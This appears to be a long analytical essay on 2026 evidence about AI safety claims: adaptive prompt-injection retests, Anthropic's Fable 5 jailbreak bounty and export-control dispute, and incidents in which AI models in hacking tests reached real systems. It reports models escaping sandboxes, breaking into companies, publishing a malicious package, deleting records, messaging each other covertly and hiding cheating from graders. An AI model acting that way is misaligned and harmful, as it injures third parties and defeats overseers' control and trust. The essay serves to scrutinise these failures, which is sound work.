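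Publication makes the problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 teams each build a defence and only 10 defences are good. Every team tries hard to break its own, but 30% of the teams with a bad defence fail to find the weakness. If teams publish whatever they couldn't break, readers see 10 good defences and 27 bad ones. Nearly three quarters of the published defences are bad, even though every team tested its work and reported the result honestly.

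Researchers who retest defences have the opposite incentive, since breaking twelve out of twelve makes a better paper than breaking five. But others can confirm a working attack by running it, and they have no such check on whether a defence's author searched hard enough for one. Nasr and colleagues also inspected their successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the scoring program.

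### Retests in 2026

Later retests have also found that adaptive attacks do better than fixed ones, but by varying amounts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, for a small open model, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had done well against fixed attacks. That is well below what Nasr and colleagues found, so a retest's result also depends on the attacker. The paper also proposes a competing defence, which gives its authors some reason to want the older ones to fail.

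In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that their best automated method succeeded about 45% of the time against a small open model but only about 5% against GPT-5. Attacks they developed on small models did not transfer to GPT-5. A reader in June might reasonably have hoped that the leading models were becoming too hard to attack.

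In November, researchers at Google DeepMind published a test that weakens this hope. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had sixteen AI agents share notes on each attack and make up to 320 tries in total. The attacker's goal was usually harmless, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutor to record a blood pressure reading. This let the researchers test whether a model obeys a stranger's instructions, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous request. The results therefore don't show how often the models would do something harmful.

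Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models tested. It resisted attacks from weaker Gemini models in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries. When another copy of Gemini 4 Argon attacked it, it resisted in 87 scenarios for 150 tries and in only 66 for the full number of tries. Three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each resisted in one scenario. If Google had tested only the weaker attackers, it could have truthfully reported a perfect score.

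### Designs that limit what an agent can do

The defences that have held up best in these tests do not depend on a model recognising an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine ways to stop a model from revealing secrets under more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Developers must specify what such a filter looks for, so it suits a stored password better than the general contents of a business plan.

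CaMeL, a design for agents, uses two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a meeting date in an email and add it to the calendar. The planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that reads the email, extracts the date and creates the entry. The second model reads the email and returns the date, but it cannot change the program. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent does not do so, because the program has no step for forwarding email. An attacker can still put a false date in the email. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and checks this before the agent acts.

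According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kind it covers succeeded. It needed nearly three times as much text processing. Five members of the team that retested the twelve defences, including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped design CaMeL, one of the systems the team left out. They had a sound reason for leaving it out, since an attack can't alter a plan that the agent made before reading the attack. But CaMeL has not been through the same kind of test as the twelve.

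Few designs of this type have been tested against adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation* includes a small test of Progent, which checks each action against rules about what the agent may do. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the agent used a weak model and the researchers tried only one kind of adaptive attack.

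Results also depend on how much power the agent needs for its work. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to agents that type commands into a computer, and found no clear reduction in attacks across five models. It limits this conclusion to its own versions of the defences. One likely reason is that a single command can read, delete or send almost anything, so a rule that allows commands leaves the agent able to do a great deal. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes another gap that appears when several agents work together. One agent may pass on database text containing an attacker's instruction, and the next agent's planning model then reads it directly.

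Some tasks don't suit these designs. If a user tells an agent to do whatever a client's email asks, the agent can't settle its plan before reading the email. The designs also do little against jailbreaks, where the harm usually lies in what the model writes.

### How far the record applies to products

The retests gave attackers some advantages they would not have against a commercial product. For example, the automated attacker could see how confident a detector was after each try, and nobody suspended its account. Most of the defences were research prototypes, tested one at a time, while a developer combines several safeguards and keeps updating them.

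Combining safeguards helps less than it would if they failed independently. In that case, three safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would let only 1 attack in 1,000 past all three. But an adaptive attacker looks for a text that defeats them together, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against several detectors combined. In one test, Kurakin and colleagues attacked a public version of Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's safeguards switched on, and broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. Without those safeguards, the same attacking model had broken about 89% of scenarios within 150 tries. The scenarios and the number of tries also differed, so the safeguards can't be credited with the whole improvement, though they may well account for some of it.

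Watching for abuse can help too, because even successful attackers usually fail several times first. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with the defences in the table, the typical successful search took between 14 and 46 tries. A developer that notices the failures could suspend the account before the attack works. This is less likely to work if the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts, and it can't work if the attacker practises on a downloaded model and the resulting attack also works on the developer's model. Updates also help, but mainly against attacks the developer already knows about.

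Suppose a published defence relies on recognising attacks, and only its authors have tested it. A reasonable starting guess is that its claimed figure has a one in ten chance of surviving a well-resourced retest. This is a judgement based on the counts above, in which 5% to 14% of defences held. If the defence then passed an independent test as demanding as the one in the invented example at the start, with a likelihood ratio of 9, the chance would rise to 50%.

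A product with several safeguards and active monitoring should get a higher starting figure, but nobody has retested a representative sample of products, so there is no evidence for a specific number. A buyer can at least ask the developer how capable its test attacker was, since Gemini 4 Argon lost its perfect score when an equally capable model attacked it.

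## Claude Fable 5 and the claim that no universal jailbreak was found

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty, in which it paid outsiders to attack its safeguards, had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats a model's safeguards across most requests of a forbidden kind. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, and Anthropic switched the model off for every customer.

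### Why Fable 5 needed strong safeguards

Claude Mythos 5 is the restricted version of the model behind Fable. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88% of trials. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, did so in 9%.

Anthropic wanted Fable's users to have the model's other abilities without this one. A simple detector monitored the model's internal activity in every conversation and passed anything suspicious to a second AI system, which helped decide whether to block it. If it was blocked, Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place on most of Anthropic's products. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect these classifiers to be perfect but did expect them to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This claim is more useful than the one about 1,000 hours because it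 specifies the attacker and the time, so a good team could disprove it within a week if it were false.

### Which model the testers attacked

Testers spent most of the 1,000 hours on a different model. In the public bounty, contestants attacked Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable's. The table shows the main outside tests in the system card.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | What worked |
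|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then parts of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A Firefox exploit and, with other jailbreaks, several simpler tasks |
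| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Nothing |

If the 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 took 1,000 hours, each took 36 seconds on average. At that pace, the 2,000 submissions against Fable would amount to about 20 hours. The private contestants may have worked more slowly and carefully, but the evidence about Fable was still much thinner than the announcement implied. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* repeated the 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours without mentioning that the contestants had attacked Opus 4.8.

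Anthropic disclosed the substitution and other limits in the system card. Contestants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifiers blocked them. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back, and it completed 5% of a set of mostly simple tasks with Fable, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards. This supports Anthropic's claim that Fable was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor.

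The outside results also varied with the attacker's methods. One unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable answered none of its harmful questions. The UK government's institute developed its own jailbreak and got answers to such questions within hours, but had not yet used it to complete long tasks reliably when Fable was released. Anthropic therefore wrote in the launch announcement that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far", and that the institute had made progress towards one. The qualification about long tasks is important because a jailbreak that gets answers to many single questions may already help a criminal who can do the rest of the work.

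### What an unsuccessful contest proves

Bruce Schneier's *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) explains why this kind of evidence is weak. Companies at the time offered prizes to anyone who could break their encryption and treated the lack of a winner as proof that it was strong. Schneier argued that the contests often withheld information a real attacker would have, that nobody knew who had tried or how hard, and that the prizes were too small to pay for skilled work. A product that survived a contest was therefore not obviously more trustworthy than one that had never had one.

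His argument about prizes applies to jailbreaks too. Suppose an expert who charges $200 an hour thinks that 100 hours of work would give them a 50% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for one. The expert would normally charge $20,000 for that much work, but the expected prize is at most $12,500, so they stay away. A criminal gang that expected to make $1 million from the same jailbreak would start at once. Anthropic seems to have met a version of this problem, since it continued the private Fable bounty with hourly pay, partly to keep testers interested in such a difficult task.

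Anthropic's bounty was better than the contests Schneier criticised in one way, because the company also hired specialist firms and let the UK institute choose its own methods. These testers found most of the weaknesses in the table. A reader judging the strength of the safeguards should give the testers' few days of work more weight than the crowd's 1,000 hours.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had also survived one contest and then failed another. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty in which 183 people attacked a prototype. To count as universal, a single jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic developed a new version. In automated tests with 10,000 attack prompts, the new classifiers reduced the share that succeeded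 from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack this version. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a "borderline-universal" one, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The new version was more permissive, so its failure doesn't prove that the prototype would have failed too. But the result shows that a contest in which no attacker succeeds is a poor predictor of how the next product will hold up. This limitation applies to Fable because its bounty also relied mostly on a substitute.

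### Why "universal" matters

An attacker rarely needs a universal jailbreak. If an extortion scheme requires five kinds of forbidden help, five narrow jailbreaks are enough, though finding them takes more work. Two of the winning teams in 2025 passed every level this way. So Anthropic's claim could have been true even if people had found hundreds of narrow jailbreaks for Fable.

A narrow jailbreak can also be serious. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. Without safeguards, the model behind Fable is about ten times as successful at this task. Nobody reported whether the same attack would have worked on Fable. If it had, it would have unlocked one of the abilities Anthropic most wanted to block, yet Anthropic could still have truthfully said that no universal jailbreak had been found.

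Some narrow jailbreaks did work on Fable. The bug bounty company 0DIN tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on the model before access ended. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN sells a tool for running such tests, so it benefits if customers worry about jailbreaks, but it also credited Anthropic with the improvement. The count doesn't measure how much harm each jailbreak could do.

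Soon after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have "liberated" Fable and published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only got around the model's conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, and had not defeated the separate classifiers. It added that Fable had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

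Pliny and Anthropic defined a jailbreak differently. Pliny counted getting answers the model would normally refuse, while Anthropic counted only meaningful help with a serious attack. Anthropic's definition is better for judging danger, and the new classifiers didn't cover psychological manipulation, so Pliny's success on that subject couldn't show that they had failed. But outsiders couldn't check which model had written each answer. Anthropic also said that a review of recent use had found no successful circumvention. This is weak reassurance, because a jailbreak that evades the classifiers might also evade a review.

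### How the government came to act

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. But it also makes competing models, so its motives are hard to judge.

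The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those among its own employees. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

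In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official gave the jailbreak as the reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another possible motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If officials had several reasons to act, outsiders can't tell from the order alone how dangerous those officials thought Amazon's method was.

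### Three accounts of how serious the method was

Officials considered the method a serious threat and Anthropic's response careless. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that a trusted partner had broken the barrier between the consumer model and the cyber capabilities of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that, according to Sacks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people use a cyberweapon must be serious.

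In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak found a few minor, known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It objected that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if applied to everyone.

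Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, read the report at Anthropic's request. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day.

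Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so criticising the order may have lost her some goodwill. But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she has opposed broad export controls on security tools for years. Techzine's *Fix this code* reports that more than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order. Moussouris acknowledged that they had not read the report, so their signatures are evidence about whether export controls are a sensible response to jailbreaks, but not about this jailbreak.

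Anthropic's account changed in one respect. On 12 June it mentioned only the discovery of flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. A script that tests a repair often has to trigger the flaw, so this may be the same kind of script Moussouris described. Still, Anthropic says it built the classifiers to block Fable from automatically generating exploits, so readers of the first statement would have wanted to know about this code.

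Anthropic also reported that all eight other models it tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. This claim is fairly credible because Amazon and the government both had the report and could have contradicted it, and Anthropic badly needed the government's trust at the time.

But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. If those flaws were easy to find, the test can't show whether Fable, used with the same method on harder code, might find flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic's conclusion that the method had exposed no ability unique to Mythos is well supported for the examples Amazon tried, but officials could reasonably have worried about others. No side published a test of the method on difficult flaws with both Fable and weaker models, which would have been needed to settle the matter.

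### What "over 99% of cases" means

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report "in over 99% of cases". This claim is much more specific than "no universal jailbreak", but it covers only one method, which Anthropic had studied and trained the classifier to catch. The retests of published defences showed that such results are weak evidence that a defence will stop a method the attacker has revised.

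Anthropic didn't say how many cases it had tried or how much they varied. A 99% rate would be impressive against people trying to get around the new classifier, but only a modest achievement if Anthropic had repeated Amazon's prompts with small changes. Outsiders couldn't find out which it was through their own tests because they didn't have Amazon's report. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

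*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the figure and the view of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but both came from Anthropic. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with the company to analyse and approve Fable. His statement makes it unlikely that Anthropic badly misrepresented CAISI, but it doesn't supply the missing details.

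Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, but didn't give a rate. In a hypothetical million coding requests, 100 might be attempts to use Amazon's method. A classifier that stops 99 of these but also blocks 1% of honest requests would interrupt about 10,000 honest requests, or roughly 100 for every attack it stops. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 99 attacks would have done, which would be very little if Anthropic was right that weaker models could have given attackers the same help.

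Moussouris had predicted this. She complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that ordinary debugging now sent defenders to a weaker model, while attackers could use foreign models that the US could not restrict. People had complained about overblocking before the new classifier. According to SC Media, security researcher Matt Suiche found that even a request to write secure code triggered the original safeguards. Anthropic had deliberately made those safeguards strict so that a jailbreak would usually unlock only requests that were probably harmless.

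### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July, it published a draft scale developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores.

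| Criterion | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

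A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. Assessors can raise the total for special reasons, such as when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. Not allowing them to lower it is a good rule, because a developer has more reason to understate a jailbreak than to exaggerate it.

Under the draft, a jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is right, Amazon's method also scores zero, however easy it is to use.

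Measuring a jailbreak's severity by what it adds to what attackers can get elsewhere makes sense, because blocking the rest protects nobody. But the baseline rises whenever a developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards. Jailbreaks of every other model are then rated less severe, although attackers as a whole can do more damage than before. The scale helps a developer decide which report to deal with first, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous AI systems have become overall.

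The developer also decides what counts as widely available and whether an output would help an expert. Microsoft had similar power when it rated its own Copilot flaws. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers. He and a co-author write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers already dispute the severity of what outsiders report. Researchers in the bounty programmes must sign confidentiality agreements, and the companies grade the reports against criteria the researchers never see.

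A published scale is better than secret criteria because a researcher who disagrees with a score can at least point to the criterion. The scores would be more convincing if someone other than the developer assigned them, or if the developer published the score for each criterion along with the total. Amazon's involvement helps a little, since Amazon had just shown it was willing to report a partner to the government.

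### From "universal" to "critical"

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the release of Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Anthropic claimed that nobody had found a "critical severity" jailbreak for this model. Its earlier claim, about Fable 5, was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and neither claim implies the other. Breadth is one of four criteria in the draft scale, so a universal jailbreak that is hard to use might not be critical, and assessors could rate a narrow one critical if its results were bad enough.

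If "critical" means the same as in the draft, the new claim could also be true however many jailbreaks were rated high, one level down. And if a tester finds a powerful jailbreak and keeps it secret, the jailbreak gets a zero for discoverability, which lowers its total score. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes the score a worse measure of how strong the safeguards are, because a criminal with the same skills might find the same jailbreak and not report it.

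Anthropic had meanwhile changed what it was trying to block. Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to its system card. By September, Anthropic therefore allowed much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a trick to obtain in June. This is consistent with Anthropic's and Moussouris's view that the June method was mostly harmless. It also means a count of jailbreaks can fall because the developer permits more, so a comparison of the two versions should begin with what each one forbids.

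### The cost of candour

Anthropic had warned the public for months that its Mythos models were dangerous. It restricted the first one in April, and when it launched Fable it wrote that such models could cause serious damage without safeguards. Officials later used these warnings against it. Sacks said that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that keeping Fable available was inconsistent with its reputation for safety. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level.

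Willison thought the warnings had misled people without technical training. They had heard for months that models able to carry out cyberattacks were uniquely dangerous, and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help secure code.

Anthropic had also said at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. Officials nevertheless reportedly asked for guardrails that nobody could bypass. If they did, they wanted something that Anthropic had already said it probably could not provide, and that no competitor could provide either. Sacks publicly asked for less, saying the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched this one jailbreak.

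Officials would deny that they punished Anthropic for its candour. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a similar complaint from a senior official, and says the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection. By the officials' account, a company could warn just as openly and avoid export controls by responding faster.

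Other companies may not read it that way. Before June, a developer that called its model dangerous also made the model sound powerful, so the warning served as advertising. Now such a warning may draw regulators' attention. This should make future warnings rarer and, in Spence's terms, more credible, because a developer that doesn't believe its own warning has less reason to give it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 new models are dangerous. When warnings are good publicity, developers warn about 36 of the dangerous models and 30 of the other 60, so 55% of warnings are correct. After governments start acting on warnings, developers warn about only 24 of the dangerous models and 6 of the others. Now 80% of warnings are correct, but 16 dangerous models are released without one, up from 4. Readers can therefore trust each warning more, but should worry more when a model has no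 warning.

Independent tests reduce a developer's incentive to stay quiet. The UK institute found that Mythos 5 was better at attacking small, weakly defended company networks than any publicly available model it had tested. Governments could have learned this even if Anthropic had said nothing, so silence would not necessarily have protected the company. A developer gains more by staying quiet about weaknesses that only its own staff can find.

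Anthropic didn't become less open straight away. In its 30 June statement, it repeated that no model can be fully robust to jailbreaks and said it expected people to find more of them in Fable. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share misuse reports with it before publishing them. Officials will therefore learn of some weaknesses earlier than before, but Anthropic made no similar promise to its customers.

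## The 2026 break-ins during cybersecurity tests and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, nine days apart, that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic published enough dates for outsiders to compare how soon each company noticed the break-ins, whom it told and how accurate its first explanation turned out to be.

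In such a test, the developer often has the model play capture the flag, a game in which it must find data hidden on a practice network. The developer turns off the safeguards that would normally block hacking to see what the model can do without them. The sandbox, which should keep the model off the real internet, is then the main protection for everyone else.

### How the models reached real systems

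OpenAI's sandbox let models fetch software packages from an internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet, starting on 8 July. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems, and they downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

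Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, so the models didn't have to break out of the environment to reach real systems. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it mistook for the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so that it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

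### Who knew what, and when

| | First break-in | Developer identified it | Victims told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown party |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 24 July | 27 July, except one that Anthropic had not yet reached | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

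Both companies could have worked out what had happened sooner, but once they had, they acted quickly. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day, and Anthropic took three days, including a weekend.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on the package server and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights, took it offline and made repairs. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI responded within hours if we count from 20 July, but the first of these warnings came more than six weeks before the attack.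 OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

The public learned this in stages. In mid-August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported new details about how the agents had communicated before the attack. In September the public learned of another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months. If so, its silence about the wiki is harder to excuse than its slowness over Hugging Face, because it knew about the wiki takeover and disclosed a different incident without mentioning it.

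Anthropic had evidence of the break-ins in its own files but had not read it. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three break-ins within a day or so. Outsiders could not have inferred from its silence before July whether any break-ins had occurred, because Anthropic had not yet looked for them.

The public learned of another incident from the tester, the UK AI Security Institute, which reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had acted beyond the scope of one of the institute's tests and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic published it on 23 October, eleven weeks after the institute's first report.

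### What the companies gave up by disclosing

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July is weak evidence that it would disclose an attack that nobody else had noticed, because it had little choice about disclosing this one. Hugging Face had already announced the attack. When OpenAI called on 20 July, Hugging Face said that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server, so Hugging Face would probably have identified OpenAI soon.

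Anthropic's July announcement is better evidence of that. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions. PyPI's automatic checks had removed the malicious package, but no one has reported that PyPI connected it to Anthropic. Anthropic might have been able to say nothing without being found out. But Irregular also knew, and after OpenAI's disclosure journalists and officials were likely to ask every other developer whether it had had similar incidents. A company that expects the question has good reason to answer it before it is asked, as the experiments on stealing thunder suggest.

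OpenAI disclosed more in its technical report than in its first announcement, including that its staff had let the June test continue and that its models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the program that graded them. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either fact on their own. Some of the report's assurances deserve less credit. OpenAI writes that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. It gives no starting rate in that passage, so a reader can't tell whether the result is one attack in 200 runs or one in a million. In one heading, OpenAI still describes the tests as taking place "in a secure environment".

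### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the main fault lay in the test's set-up rather than the model's behaviour. It thought Claude had attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of the exercise. Anthropic also listed differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, including that Anthropic's most recent model had stopped after identifying its target as real.

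On 9 September Anthropic published a much less favourable account.

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three | Four |
| What Opus 4.7 did | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Main explanation | The models wrongly but arguably reasonably believed that they were in a simulation | The models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on |
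| Why the newest model stopped | It recognised that the target was real | Same, but this may have been luck, since it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode |

Anthropic changed its mind mainly because of an experiment. Its researchers restarted the models from various points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence about whether the targets were real. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the targets were fake, it should have attacked less when they looked more real. Added realism did not meaningfully change its behavior, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence that the targets were real was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs on the basis of what Claude wrote.

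The UK institute's test is also evidence against blaming the set-up. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain what happened.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had written to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company later backed away from this explanation and Dario Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. Members of Congress who read only the letter would have had the wrong explanation from the organisation best placed to know the cause.

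The Supreme Court's distinction in Williamson's case works well here. Anthropic gained nothing by admitting that its models had broken into three organisations, and the admission proved true, though incomplete. The parts it had to revise were the ones that served its interests, where it blamed the configuration and compared itself favourably with OpenAI. In July, an outsider with no special knowledge of AI could have believed the admission and withheld judgment on the rest.

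Anthropic's correction was also an admission against its own interest, since hardly anyone else had the records. But by then it had signed an agreement for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, to investigate the incidents. The agreement let METR read the transcripts and speak to employees, who could share confidential information. METR would probably have noticed the weaknesses in July's explanation, so Anthropic had good reason to find them first. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, so the outside review was useful even before METR published anything.

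### Whether there were more break-ins

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed some that also had internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet use, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

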